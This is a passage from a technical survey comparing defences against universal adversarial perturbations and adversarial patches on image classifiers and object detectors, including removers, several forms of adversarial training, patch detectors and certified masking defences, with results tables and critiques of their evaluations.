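Borkar and colleagues moved the remover inside the classifier. A convolutional filter slides a small grid of weights across its input and outputs a weighted sum at each position. As with the single neuron in the first section, the sum of the absolute weights limits how far a perturbation can shift the output. Filters with the largest sums can therefore amplify a perturbation most, and a defender can rank filters by this sum without seeing any attack.

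To check the ranking, the researchers removed the effect of a perturbation from the most vulnerable half of the filters in the first layer. On 1,000 images, the attack had reduced CaffeNet's accuracy from 58% to 10%, and this correction restored it to 56%. VGG-16's accuracy had fallen from 69% to 25% and recovered to 67%. A real defence has no clean copy of the image, so it must learn the correction. The researchers place a small trainable network after each of up to six layers to correct only the outputs of the vulnerable half of the filters. The classifier's own weights stay frozen, as with the PRN.

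The training set again consisted of synthetic perturbations, with 2,000 made from 25 real ones. Each step replaced the current pattern $v_s$ with $\alpha v_i+(1-\alpha)v_s$, where $v_i$ is a random real perturbation and $\alpha$ a random number between 0 and 1, until the result was longer than the shortest real perturbation. A weighted average of two nearly perpendicular patterns is shorter than the longer of them, and usually much shorter, so the process could normally stop only when one real perturbation dominated the mixture. The 2,000 patterns are therefore probably close to the 25 originals, and the training set is again less varied than its size suggests.

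Both learned removers had trained only on perturbations from the search algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, but the comparison also tested them on other attacks. These were NAG, the diversity-seeking generator described earlier; GAP, another trained generator; Fast Feature Fool and G-UAP, which need no training images; Singular Fool, which uses the singular vectors of a network's internal layers; and sPGD, which follows the gradient over batches of images. The table also includes pixel deflection, a defence that does not train on universal perturbations and instead moves some pixels at random, then smooths the image. All figures are accuracy on a test set with half its images perturbed, as a share of accuracy on clean images.

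| Attack and classifier | No defence | PRN | Pixel deflection | Feature regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training generator, CaffeNet | 59.6% | 93.6% | 87.3% | 97.6% |
| Training generator, ResNet-152 | 67.0% | 83.4% | 84.5% | 98.2% |
| Fast Feature Fool, CaffeNet | 64.5% | 72.9% | 84.7% | 94.1% |
| NAG, CaffeNet | 67.0% | 66.0% | 76.7% | 84.0% |
| Singular Fool, CaffeNet | 81.5% | 73.2% | 87.1% | 91.4% |
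| GAP, ResNet-152 | 64.0% | 77.4% | 78.4% | 92.2% |
| G-UAP, ResNet-152 | 72.6% | 77.7% | 80.7% | 91.4% |
| sPGD, ResNet-152 | 67.1% | 82.3% | 89.0% | 97.6% |

On CaffeNet, the PRN did better than pixel deflection against the generator it was trained on, but worse against the other three. Against NAG and Singular Fool, it did worse than no defence. This is good evidence that much of what it learned was specific to one generator. The ResNet-152 results are weaker evidence. Akhtar and colleagues had trained PRNs only for CaffeNet, VGG-F and GoogLeNet, so the PRN may have done poorly on ResNet-152 partly because it was made for a different classifier. The same may be true of VGG-16, where the PRN scored 69.0%, compared with 68.1% for no defence.

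Feature regeneration held up much better across generators, even though its training examples came from the same algorithm. A defence's design therefore affects what it learns, as does the type of variants in its training set. NAG was still the hardest attack for feature regeneration, and a score of 84.0% means accuracy on perturbed images was only about two thirds of normal. Its developers also ran these tests of the rival method themselves.

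In the adaptive comparison, an attacker with full access to the defence changed at most 42% of CaffeNet's labels, after 600 passes, compared with 87% for the PRN. This comparison needs more caution because Borkar and colleagues had trained their defence further on perturbations computed against it, and the PRN had no such training. Some of the difference probably comes from that extra training rather than from working inside the classifier.

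In another experiment, the attacker knew the method but had to compute perturbations on a defended copy of a different network. Three other defended networks scored 88.9% to 96.3% against perturbations computed on defended CaffeNet and ResNet-152. Hiding which classifier is in use may therefore help even when the method is public.

### A comparison from 2025

In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) retested feature regeneration against targeted attacks, which succeed only if the classifier gives the label the attacker chose. The success rate was 1.1%, but the classifiers labelled only 46.8% of the perturbed images correctly. The defence stopped nearly all the errors the attacker chose but left many others. Training the defence was also slow, because it needed 25 real perturbations and each took more than 40 minutes to compute.

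The same comparison included DensePure, a remover that needs no examples of universal perturbations and so cannot overfit to a particular generator of them. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into natural images, to make several cleaned versions of each input, and takes a majority vote over their labels. Targeted attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time, and accuracy on perturbed images was 80.2%. However, accuracy on clean images fell by 12.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for feature regeneration, and every input required extra computation.

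Sun and colleagues ran adaptive attacks only on their own defence, which retrains the classifier without using universal perturbations. Across seven classifiers, it cut the average success rate of existing targeted perturbations from 79.4% to 2.8%. When they computed new perturbations against six of the retrained classifiers, the average success rate was 23.6% and the highest was 40.9%. The figures of about 1% for the two removers come from the easier, non-adaptive test, and an attacker who knew about the removers might do considerably better.

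## Experiments on training a classifier against changing universal perturbations

Unlike adding a remover, retraining changes the classifier's weights, and the most harmful universal perturbation changes with them. The trainer wants to minimise

$$\rho_{\text{uni}}(\theta)=\max_{\|v\|\le\xi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\,x+v,\,y)\big],$$

which is the average loss under the worst single perturbation $v$ for a network with parameters $\theta$. Finding that $v$ takes a search over many images, and every training step makes the result slightly out of date. Repeating the search at each step would be far too slow, so researchers have looked for cheaper substitutes. Most of their experiments date from 2016 to 2021 and are now history, since attackers have newer generators. The exception is Democratic Training, from 2025.

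### Training on a fixed set

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for the most vulnerable of their six networks, then trained the network for five more passes on data that included perturbed images. A new perturbation computed against the retrained network still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%. They computed ten more and retrained again, but the next perturbation changed 80.0%, and further rounds never brought the figure below 76.2%.

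Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suggest that the network overfits to the stored perturbations, as Zhang and colleagues also expect. The searches are also slow. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one pass through the training data took 3,118 seconds with this method and 3,840 with fictitious play, compared with 189 for ordinary adversarial training, which attacks each image separately.

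In 2025, Sun and colleagues again used a fixed set of ten perturbations, retraining six networks to resist targeted attacks. The defender knew which label the attacker wanted. The attacks' average success rate fell from about 77% to 22.3%, with no loss of clean accuracy. This looks better than the 2016 result, but Sun and colleagues do not mention recomputing the attack against the retrained networks, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did.

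### One perturbation updated with the weights

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, store a single perturbation and update it after every batch of images. They first adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed batch $B$, then adjust the perturbation to raise it:

$$v\leftarrow\Pi\Big(v+\xi\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_v\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}L(\theta,x+v,y)\Big)\Big).$$

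Here $\Pi$ brings every value back within the budget $\xi$. One batch changes the weights only slightly, so the perturbation from the previous batch is a good starting point for the next. The method takes twice as long as ordinary training, because each batch needs a second gradient calculation. A faster version gets both gradients from one calculation and adds almost no time to ordinary training.

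They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale and computed new universal perturbations against each trained network.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under a new universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| One-step attack on each image | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Seven-step attack on each image | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal adversarial training | 93.5% | 91.8% |
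| Low-cost version | 93.5% | 86.1% |

The seven-step method needed about four times as much computation as universal adversarial training. On ImageNet, with a budget of 10 and AlexNet, an older network, universal adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 56.4% to 49.5%. The version that used less computation reached only 28.3% accuracy under attack.

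### New perturbations for each batch

Mummadi and colleagues' shared adversarial training splits each batch into groups of $s$ images and computes one new perturbation for each group in a few gradient steps from a random start. It then trains the network on the perturbed images and does not store the perturbations. This takes the same amount of computation as ordinary adversarial training, which is the case $s=1$.

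A perturbation that fools 64 images is not necessarily universal, but it is closer to universal than one made for a single image. Let $\rho^{(s)}$ be the average loss when $s$ images share each perturbation. If two groups merge, they have to share one perturbation, which cannot do more total harm than the best choice for each group. Doubling the group size therefore never raises the loss:

$$\rho^{(1)}\ge\rho^{(2)}\ge\rho^{(4)}\ge\dots\ge\rho_{\text{uni}}.$$

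Training with larger groups thus minimises a tighter upper bound on the relevant loss. In practice, the search only approximates each maximum, so this does not guarantee robustness.

Mummadi and colleagues also cap the loss the attack can gain from any one image. Without a cap, a shared perturbation could produce a high overall loss by causing extreme errors on a few images and leaving the rest correctly labelled. With their cap, the attack gains nothing from pushing the probability of the correct label below 20%. Shafahi and colleagues use a similar cap.

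The table gives the size, on the 0–255 scale, of the smallest universal perturbation found that caused errors on 75% of images. A better search might find a smaller one.

| Data | No defence | Shared training, no loss of clean accuracy | Shared training, lower clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.9 | 22.7 | 44.1 (accuracy falls from 93.3% to 90%) |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 8.4 | 15.0 | 25.6 (accuracy falls from 77.6% to 72.7%) |

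On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training came within about 5 points of these figures at the same clean accuracy. Shared training with groups of 64 also did better when the attacker used the search algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, so its advantage was not specific to one method of generating perturbations.

Another test used Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which the network labels every pixel. The attacker tried to make the network report the same false scene for any photograph. This took a perturbation of size 19.9 against the undefended network, 62.5 after ordinary adversarial training and 111.7 after shared training. But when the attacker could design a perturbation for each photograph, ordinary training did better: the attack took a perturbation of size 11, compared with 5.9 after shared training. Mummadi and colleagues explain that a perturbation made for one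 photograph can both erase its edges and add false structure. A universal perturbation can only add structure, because the attacker does not know where the edges will be, and shared training mainly teaches the network to resist additions.

### A large collection of starting patterns

Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, combine storage with fresh computation. They store 1,000 patches as starting points for attacks, each with its own target label and step size to keep the collection varied. The patches begin as shrunken training images. For each image in a batch, the trainer does the following:

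1. Draw five stored patches at random and choose the one that raises the loss most.
2. Improve the chosen patch $u$ with five gradient steps towards its target label, which gives a new patch $v$.
3. Train the network on the image with $v$ pasted in.
4. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the new one, $u\leftarrow 0.75\,u+0.25\,v$.

Training took about two days on one graphics processor, an hour longer than ordinary adversarial training. Training without attacks took 11 hours.

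The main test used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 by 64 pixel images. The patches covered 14% of each image. The attacker computed new patches over 2,500 steps, trying 21 combinations of settings. Some searches started from random noise and others from a shrunken image. A further attack allowed only coarse patterns, and another started from patches that had worked earlier in the network's training. The table shows accuracy averaged over five training runs.

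| Training | Clean | Noise start | Image start | Coarse patterns | Earlier patches | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 55% | 3% | 3% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Attack on each image | 57% | 6% | 7% | 12% | 17% | 6% |
| Shared | 58% | 7% | 7% | 12% | 33% | 6% |
| Universal | 49% | 41% | 9% | 15% | 12% | 9% |
| Meta | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% | 55% | 53% |

Universal adversarial training would have seemed fairly effective in tests that started only from noise. Earlier patches still worked against it too, which is the kind of forgetting that fictitious play is meant to prevent. Metzen and colleagues conclude that a single, slowly updated perturbation is neither strong nor varied enough to train against.

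However, Metzen and colleagues updated the perturbation more slowly than Shafahi and colleagues had. They changed each pixel of the stored patch by 0.01 per batch on a scale from 0 to 1, so a pixel needed 100 batches to go from black to white. They used the same step in a separate test on small universal perturbations with a budget of 0.078, where it was about an eighth of the budget. Shafahi and colleagues had moved each value by the full budget per batch. Metzen and colleagues say that they did not tune the step size extensively, so their test is good evidence against training with a slowly updated perturbation, but weaker evidence against training with a single perturbation in general.

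In that separate test, meta adversarial training kept 39% accuracy under the worst attack, compared with 21% for ordinary adversarial training and 17% for universal adversarial training. It lowered clean accuracy from 55% to 48%, rather than improving it as before.

They also tested a traffic-light detector on photographs in which the patch covered 0.45% of the image and never overlapped a light. They measured mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls when the detector misses lights or reports ones that do not exist. Every network in the table scored 0.41 on clean images.

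| Training | Precision under the worst patch |
|---|---|
| No attacks | 0.09 |
| Universal adversarial training | 0.26 |
| Meta, 10 stored patches, 3 steps | 0.35 |
| The same, with patches that began as images | 0.38 |
| Meta, 10 stored patches, 1 step | 0.27 |
| Meta, 1 stored patch, 1 step | 0.17 |

Most of the remaining errors were false detections, often on patches that looked like traffic lights.

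### Democratic Training

Sun and colleagues began by measuring what a targeted universal perturbation does inside a network. They convert the activations $a$ of a layer into shares that add up to 1, then compute the entropy of those shares:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(a),\qquad H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k .$$

Entropy is high when many neurons contribute about equally and low when a few dominate. Clean and perturbed images had similar entropy in the early layers, but perturbed images had much lower entropy in the deep layers. In one ImageNet network, it was 7.1 for clean images and 5.6 for perturbed ones. If the logarithm is natural, that is equivalent to about 1,200 and 280 equally active neurons. Feeding the network the perturbation alone also produced low entropy. Sun and colleagues infer that a few features of the perturbation dominate the prediction, and they named their remedy after the opposite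 situation, in which many features decide the prediction.

The procedure takes at most 5% of the training images and changes each one, within a perturbation budget, to lower the entropy of a deep layer. It then trains the network to label both the changed and the clean images correctly. The procedure took between 7 and 36 minutes per network, and clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

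None of the five generators in the table supplied training examples. The first row covers seven networks and the others six.

| Generator | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy on perturbed images after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-UAP | 79.4% | 2.8% | 69.3% |
| sPGD | 49.7% | 0.9% | 73.4% |
| LaVAN, a patch covering 2% of the image | 60.1% | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| GAP | 63.2% | 2.5% | 71.3% |
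| SGA | 79.0% | 2.9% | 66.2% |

*LymphNode* (2026) names SGA, DM-UAP and RobustUAP as highly effective recent generators, and Sun and colleagues tested only SGA of the three.

All these perturbations were computed against the original networks. Recomputing DF-UAP against the retrained networks raised its average success to 23.6%, and accuracy on perturbed images was 48.6%. In a separate experiment, the attacker also tried to keep entropy close to normal. Attack success on the retrained network stayed below 1%, but the attacker probably never computed perturbations against that network, since success was 0.1% with the entropy objective switched off, whereas recomputing the ordinary attack against the same network gave 11.5%.

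This experiment also counts against the diagnosis. At one setting, the perturbed images had an entropy of 7.07, almost the same as that of clean images, and the attack still succeeded 75.9% of the time on the original network. Low entropy is therefore common to ordinary targeted perturbations, but an attack can succeed without it. The retrained network also resisted the normal-entropy perturbations, so it had learned to do more than correct for low entropy.

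The method was also weaker against attackers who would accept any wrong label. The share of changed labels fell from 90.7% to 30.0% on average, but for one network, VGG19, it was still 55.9%. Entropy did not clearly separate clean from perturbed images for that network.

### Diversity, strength and clean accuracy

| Method | Perturbations used in training | Strongest test reported | Change in clean accuracy |
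|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Ten, computed in advance | New search against the retrained network | None in the 2025 test |
| Universal | One, changed after every batch | Several kinds of start, in the 2021 comparison | −2 points on CIFAR-10, −7 on ImageNet |
| Shared | A few new ones per batch | New searches with two generators | 0 to −5 points, by choice |
| Meta | 1,000 stored starts, improved for each image | Several kinds of start and many settings | +4 points with patches, −7 with small perturbations |
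| Democratic | A new one for each image, none universal | New searches with up to three generators | −2 points |

Meta adversarial training was tested against the most thorough attacks, so its results are the most reliable of the five, though only for small images and a traffic-light detector. Sun and colleagues did not compare Democratic Training with universal, shared or meta adversarial training, but they did test TRADES, a form of adversarial training on individual images. TRADES gave 81.6% accuracy on perturbed images but lowered accuracy on clean images by 11 points.

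The evidence is less clear on whether a defender should collect more variants or stronger ones. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017) suggested that a more diverse pool might improve adversarial training, but did not test the idea. The overall comparison between meta and universal adversarial training cannot settle the question, because the meta version has more patches, takes more gradient steps and starts from images. Metzen and colleagues also changed one component at a time in the Tiny ImageNet test, which separates these effects better.

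| Version of meta adversarial training | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|
| Full method | 53% |
| No target labels assigned to patches | 50% |
| One patch drawn at random, not the worst of five | 48% |
| One gradient step instead of five | 45% |
| Patches that began as noise, not images | 23% |

Removing the target labels, which makes the collection less varied, caused a loss of 3 points. Weakening the attacks while keeping all 1,000 patches caused a loss of 5 to 8 points. Starting with noise caused the largest loss, but this result doesn't separate the two explanations, because starting with images leads the search to patches that are both different and more harmful. It does show that a collection of 1,000 patches protects poorly if they all start in the same way.

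In the traffic-light experiment, precision fell from 0.27 to 0.17 when the collection shrank from ten patches to one, but the number of patches may not be the only cause. Each patch had a randomly chosen step size, so the one-patch result depended heavily on a single draw. Universal adversarial training, which also stored one patch but used a fixed step size, scored 0.26.

Shared adversarial training gives clearer evidence that adding variants does not by itself make a network more robust. When groups of 64 images shared a perturbation, a batch of 128 images contained only two different perturbations, whereas ordinary adversarial training used 128. The network trained with fewer variants was more robust to universal attacks at the same clean accuracy, even though the perturbations in ordinary training did more harm to the individual images they were made for. The shared perturbations worked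 better because they were closer to the attack that the network would face.

Shafahi and colleagues varied the strength of the training attack while keeping a single stored perturbation throughout training. Updating this perturbation with the plain gradient instead of the gradient's sign made the attack weaker and the trained network more vulnerable.

Research on attacks against individual images also gives little evidence that variety helps by itself. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) examined why networks trained on one-step attacks can suddenly lose their resistance to attacks with more steps. Versions of the training attack with almost equal diversity led to this failure at different times, so diversity did not prevent it. But stronger training attacks can also cause problems. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022)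 found that networks markedly overfitted the attacked training images when the perturbation budget was large, but not when it was small.

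## Experiments on detectors of adversarial patches

Meta adversarial training protects a network from patches by changing its weights. A defence can also leave the network unchanged, find the patch in each image and cover it. This sounds easier than finding a faint perturbation, because a patch is visible and occupies one region. But the attacker can put anything in that region. With a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, each pixel value has at most 21 possible settings, whereas a value inside a patch can take all 256. A colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels, which covers 2% of a 224 by 224 image, has 3,072 values and therefore

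$$256^{3072}\approx10^{7398}$$

possible patterns. Only some of them work as attacks, but the ones that work include noise, textures, cartoon patterns and pictures of dogs. A learned patch detector has to recognise a pool whose members may share little except their effect on the network.

### Finding and covering a patch

Most of the experiments below test defences for object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object in a photograph and label it. In the usual attack, a person wears a printed patch that stops the detector from drawing a box around them. The defence scores each pixel or region for how likely it is to belong to a patch, fills in the high-scoring areas, often with black, and runs the object detector on the result.

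Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences, which look for different signs of a patch:

| Approach | Defences | Sign of a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Patch detection or segmentation | SAC, PAD, Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard | Resemblance to training patches, or (PAD) a region that does not fit the scene |
| Fixed property | LGS, Jedi, Zmask | Sharp changes between pixels (LGS), high entropy (Jedi) or unusually strong activations in the network (Zmask) |
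| Generative model | DIFFender, NutNet | A region unlike clean images |
| Certified | DetectorGuard, ObjectSeeker | None; a proof limits what a patch can do |

They tested these defences on a new dataset of 94 types of patch, made with 13 attack methods against 11 object detectors. They added the patches to photographs from two standard collections, INRIA-Person and MS COCO, to produce 56,400 images for training and 37,600 for testing, 94,000 in total. The two earlier datasets they cite had 60 types of patch in 1,011 images and 25 types in 9,266 images.

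As in the traffic-light tests, the main measure was average precision, here for detecting people. Without a defence, it averaged 30.7% across the 11 object detectors. NutNet raised it to 76.5%, PAD to 76.1%, NAPGuard to 75.9% and SAC to only 60.9%. PAD needed about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for video.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how accurately each defence located the patch, using the overlap between the marked area and the true one:

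$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{patch pixels marked}}{\text{patch pixels marked}+\text{patch pixels missed}+\text{other pixels marked}}.$$

NAPGuard was by far the most accurate on this measure, but NutNet stopped more attacks with only average accuracy. Covering part of a patch may be enough to disable it, and covering too much can hide the person. In tests with printed patches, PAD often mistook people for patches and covered them.

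Natural-looking patches were the hardest to remove. SAC improved average precision by 12 to 18 points against three ordinary attacks, but by almost nothing against two that produce natural-looking patches. Contrary to a common explanation, Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between the two groups. They attribute the failure to the natural-looking patches having a different distribution from the others. However, these patches also did less harm, leaving average precision at 71–73% with SAC in place, compared with 49–59% under the ordinary ones. An attacker facing SAC would therefore do better with an ordinary patch, even though SAC partly removes it.

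### Retraining on more types of patch

Zheng and colleagues retrained three of the defences on their dataset, leaving out patches from two attack methods, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt. The table gives average precision for people before and after retraining. The second column averages the results for five attack methods that were in the training set.

| Defence | Five methods in training | AdvCloak (held out) | AdvTshirt (held out) |
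|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61.0% → 73.9% | 4.2% → 71.3% | 34.3% → 64.5% |
| Ad-YOLO | 67.6% → 74.2% | 18.3% → 22.4% | 8.2% → 37.5% |
| NAPGuard | 76.2% → 85.6% | 52.2% → 73.2% | 50.2% → 70.9% |

They report an average improvement of 15.09 points across all three defences and all seven methods. The gain was 9.6 points for the methods used in training and 28.7 for the two held out, because the defences had started so low on those two. After retraining, all three defences still did worse on the held-out methods, by 6 points for SAC, 14 for NAPGuard and 44 for Ad-YOLO. A broader training set therefore improved performance on unseen generators, but the benefit depended heavily on the defence.

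The experiment does not isolate the effect of variety, because the new dataset also had more images than the earlier ones. The held-out patches were not entirely new either, since some AdvTshirt patches targeted YOLOv2, an object detector that training patches had also targeted.

The results for the five methods in training probably come from an easier test than the term "test set" suggests. The dataset averages 1,000 images per type of patch, so 56,400 images would amount to 56.4 types. If every type has the same number of images, at least one type must appear in both the training and test sets. The simplest split that gives these totals puts 600 images of each type in training and 400 in testing, in which case the test images would contain known patches on new photographs.

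### Patches from the same model resemble each other

Ad-YOLO's poor results on held-out methods contrast with its original evaluation. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, built it by adding a "patch" class to those YOLOv2 can recognise. It learns to detect both the patch and the person wearing it, with almost no added computing time, and does not cover the patch.

To collect varied training patches, Ji and colleagues attacked an ordinary YOLOv2 network, retrained it on the resulting patches, and repeated this with each retrained network until they had four networks. They attacked each network from five random starting points and saved ten patches during each attack, 200 in total. The patches varied greatly between networks but relatively little within the set made against each network.

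They used 160 patches for training and 40 for testing. On new photographs, average precision for people was 78.7% with training patches and 77.8% with test patches, so it was less than one percentage point lower with unseen patches.

This small loss is weak evidence of generalisation. Ji and colleagues do not report separating the patches by network or attack. If they split the patches at random, the training set contained, on average, about seven of the nine other patches from the same attack as each test patch. The test set would then consist mostly of close variants of patches that Ad-YOLO had trained on.

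A better test would treat the network under attack as part of the generator. With Ji and colleagues' data, a tester could train a detector on patches made against three networks, test it on those made against the fourth, and repeat for each network. Patches saved during the same attack should not be divided between the training and test sets. Testing protection against a new attack method requires holding out whole methods, as Zheng and colleagues did, and the most demanding test would hold out both the method and the network.

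A large test set can still contain little variety. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) offers 50,000 attacked images for quick comparisons of classifiers, but the images contain only ten different patches, all optimised against the same three networks. The paper describes the resulting evaluation as approximate. The evaluation simulates the replaying attacker described earlier, and a defence trained on those patches could pass by recognising ten patterns, which is not difficult. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), simple classifiers that used features from a standard image network detected ten patches seen in training with 97% to 100% accuracy on one dataset.

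Ji and colleagues also made new patches against Ad-YOLO itself. Average precision fell from 86.9% to 80.3%, whereas the same attack on ordinary YOLOv2 reduced it from 88.1% to 33.9%. Three networks they retrained on patches, without adding the extra class, scored between 56% and 62%. But the attack worked by lowering the network's confidence that a box contains any object, and Ad-YOLO counts a patch as an object, so the new patches may have been optimised partly to hide themselves. An attack that targeted only the "person" class might work better.

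### Attacks designed against the defence

Zheng and colleagues gave attackers full knowledge of the defences and found that many failed. SAC was easy to bypass. LGS, which looks for sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, failed when the attacker also optimised the patch to be smooth. Sharp changes are therefore an artefact of some patch generators, and a patch can be effective without them.

Jedi and Zmask held up better. Jedi detects high entropy and Zmask detects excessive activation inside the network, and suppressing either property also weakened the patch. These properties seem closer to an invariant on which the harm depends, but the two defences do not use them very effectively. Against ordinary attacks, average precision was only 58.9% for Jedi and 56.7% for Zmask, and in the worst cases it fell to 19.0% and 6.4%.

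PAD and DIFFender also resisted, PAD because it uses a large segmentation model whose gradients are difficult to exploit, and DIFFender because its output varies randomly. This is less reassuring, because both features obstruct an attacker who follows gradients but may not stop one who makes many attempts and keeps whatever works, as in the attack on PDF scanners described earlier.

### Incremental Patch Generation

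Making varied patches for training takes a lot of computation. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, try to reduce this cost with Incremental Patch Generation. An ordinary attack optimises one patch on all the images available. Their method instead works as follows:

1. Draw a random subset of the $n$ available images by including each one independently with probability $d/n$, so that the subset has about $d$ images.
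2. Optimise the patch on this subset for 200 passes and save the result.
3. Draw a new subset, reset the step size and continue from the saved patch.

With $d=550$, the method made 25 patches in 112.6 hours on one graphics processor, or about 4.5 hours each, while the ordinary method needed 49.4 hours for a single patch. The new patches were slightly weaker, causing the object detector to miss 60.0% of objects on average, compared with 66.9% for the ordinary method. With $d=250$, 25 patches took 52.3 hours and caused the detector to miss 57.9% of objects on average.

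Lee and colleagues plotted a YOLOv5 network's responses to their patches and to ordinary ones, and found that the responses to theirs were more spread out. They conclude that their patches cover more of the network's weaknesses. To test this, they retrained the object detector itself on a mixture of clean images and images with 50 of the new patches.

| Object detector | Patches in the image | Objects missed |
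|---|---|---|
| Original | Random noise | 52.5% |
| Original | Generated patches | 62.1% |
| Retrained | Random noise | 17.8% |
| Retrained | Patches used in training | 16.2% |
| Retrained | New patches made against the retrained detector | 58.8% |

Retraining almost eliminated the effect of the known patches, but new patches from the same generator worked nearly as well as before. Lee and colleagues count the fall from 62.1% to 58.8% as an improvement in robustness, but the fall is very small. Their method reduced the computation needed to make patches, but the patches were not varied enough to protect against an optimising attacker. One possible reason is Ji and colleagues' observation that repeated attacks on the same network tend to give similar patches.

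The result for known patches may also be too favourable. The retrained network's mean average precision was 0.755 on images with those patches, but 0.468 on clean images. A patch should not make objects easier to find, so the two tests probably differed in some other way. For example, the patch test may have reused training photographs.

More rounds of attack and retraining help only partly. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) repeated the process on YOLOv10. Networks from later rounds were more robust than earlier ones, but patches from the next round still reduced their performance.

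### Limiting the influence of any patch

A different group of defences uses no example patches. These defences assume only that the patch fits inside a region of known maximum size, and they limit how much anything in that region can affect the prediction. The two described here protect image classifiers.

Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, start from the fact that a network combines many local features, each of which depends on part of the image called its receptive field. In ResNet-50, a common classifier, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, larger than the whole image, so a small patch can affect most of the features. PatchGuard uses a network with receptive fields only 17 pixels wide. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide, the receptive field $r$ pixels wide and neighbouring fields $s$ pixels apart, the patch can affect a square of features at most

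$$w=\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

features wide. For $p=32$, $r=17$ and $s=8$, this gives $w=6$.

Each local feature contributes a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. For every class, PatchGuard finds the $w$ by $w$ window with the most evidence, removes it and adds up the rest. Suppose that the attacker controls one window and puts evidence $e$ for a wrong class there, while the rest of the image contributes $t$. The window that PatchGuard removes contains evidence $e'$, and $e'\ge e$ because it chose the largest. The evidence that remains is therefore

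$$t+e-e'\le t .$$

A wrong class cannot end up with more evidence than the unaffected part of the image provides, however strong the patch is. Attackers can also erase evidence for the correct class in the window they control, and PatchGuard may then remove the correct-class evidence in another window. An image is certified if the correct class still has more evidence than every wrong class after both losses, wherever the patch is placed.

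On ImageNet, PatchGuard certified 26.0% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image, meaning that no such patch can change the network's correct prediction on those images. Accuracy on clean images was only 54.6%, because small receptive fields prevent the network from using the overall shape of an object.

### Covering every possible position

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, removed the restriction on the network by masking the image instead of the features. The defence uses a fixed set of masks, arranged so that at least one of them completely covers the patch wherever it is. For an image $n$ pixels wide, a patch $p$ pixels wide and $k$ mask positions along each side, the spacing and width of the masks are

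$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1 .$$

With $n=224$, $p=32$ and $k=6$, the spacing is 33 pixels and the 36 masks are each 64 pixels wide. Neighbouring masks overlap by 31 pixels, so a 32-pixel patch that extends beyond one mask fits inside the next.

PatchCleanser then classifies the image as follows:

1. Apply each mask separately and classify the 36 results. If all the labels agree, return that label.
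2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority. Keep it in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn and classify again. If all 36 labels match the label from the first mask alone, return it.
3. If no label passes step 2, return the majority label from step 1.

The guarantee requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Once a mask has covered the patch, the result is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the classifier labels it correctly. This rules out a wrong answer at each step:

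- Step 1 cannot return a wrong label, because at least one mask covers the patch and gives the correct label, which prevents unanimous agreement on a wrong one.
- Step 2 cannot return a wrong label either. Whatever the first mask is, one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the correct label.
- Step 3 could return a wrong label only if the majority in step 1 were wrong. But the mask that covers the patch would then be in the minority, and adding any second mask would still give the correct label. Step 2 would already have returned it.

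The proof does not depend on the contents of the patch, so it covers all $10^{7398}$ patterns, including those from generators that do not exist yet, and knowing how the defence works does not help an attacker.

With a vision transformer, a modern type of image classifier, PatchCleanser was 83.9% accurate on clean ImageNet images, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. The certified share depends on what the attacker may do:

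| Patches allowed | Images certified |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% | 59.0% |
| One square, 8% | 46.1% |
| One square, 25% | 20.5% |
| One rectangle of any shape, up to 1% (500 images) | 49.8% |
| Two squares, 1% each (500 images) | 45.8% |

The defender must choose the masks in advance. The guarantee no longer applies if the patch is larger than expected or if there are two patches instead of one. Overestimating the size is safer but lowers the share of images that can be certified. For two patches, the defence has to use pairs of masks at each step, and the classifier must cope with four masks at once. *CertMask* (2025), which presents a newer masking defence, also tests square patches covering 1% to 3% of each ImageNet image.

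The certified share is also measured on a labelled test set. In use, the defender does not know the correct label, so they cannot check whether PatchCleanser's guarantee covers a particular image. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking defence that can certify its answer for an image that already contains a patch.

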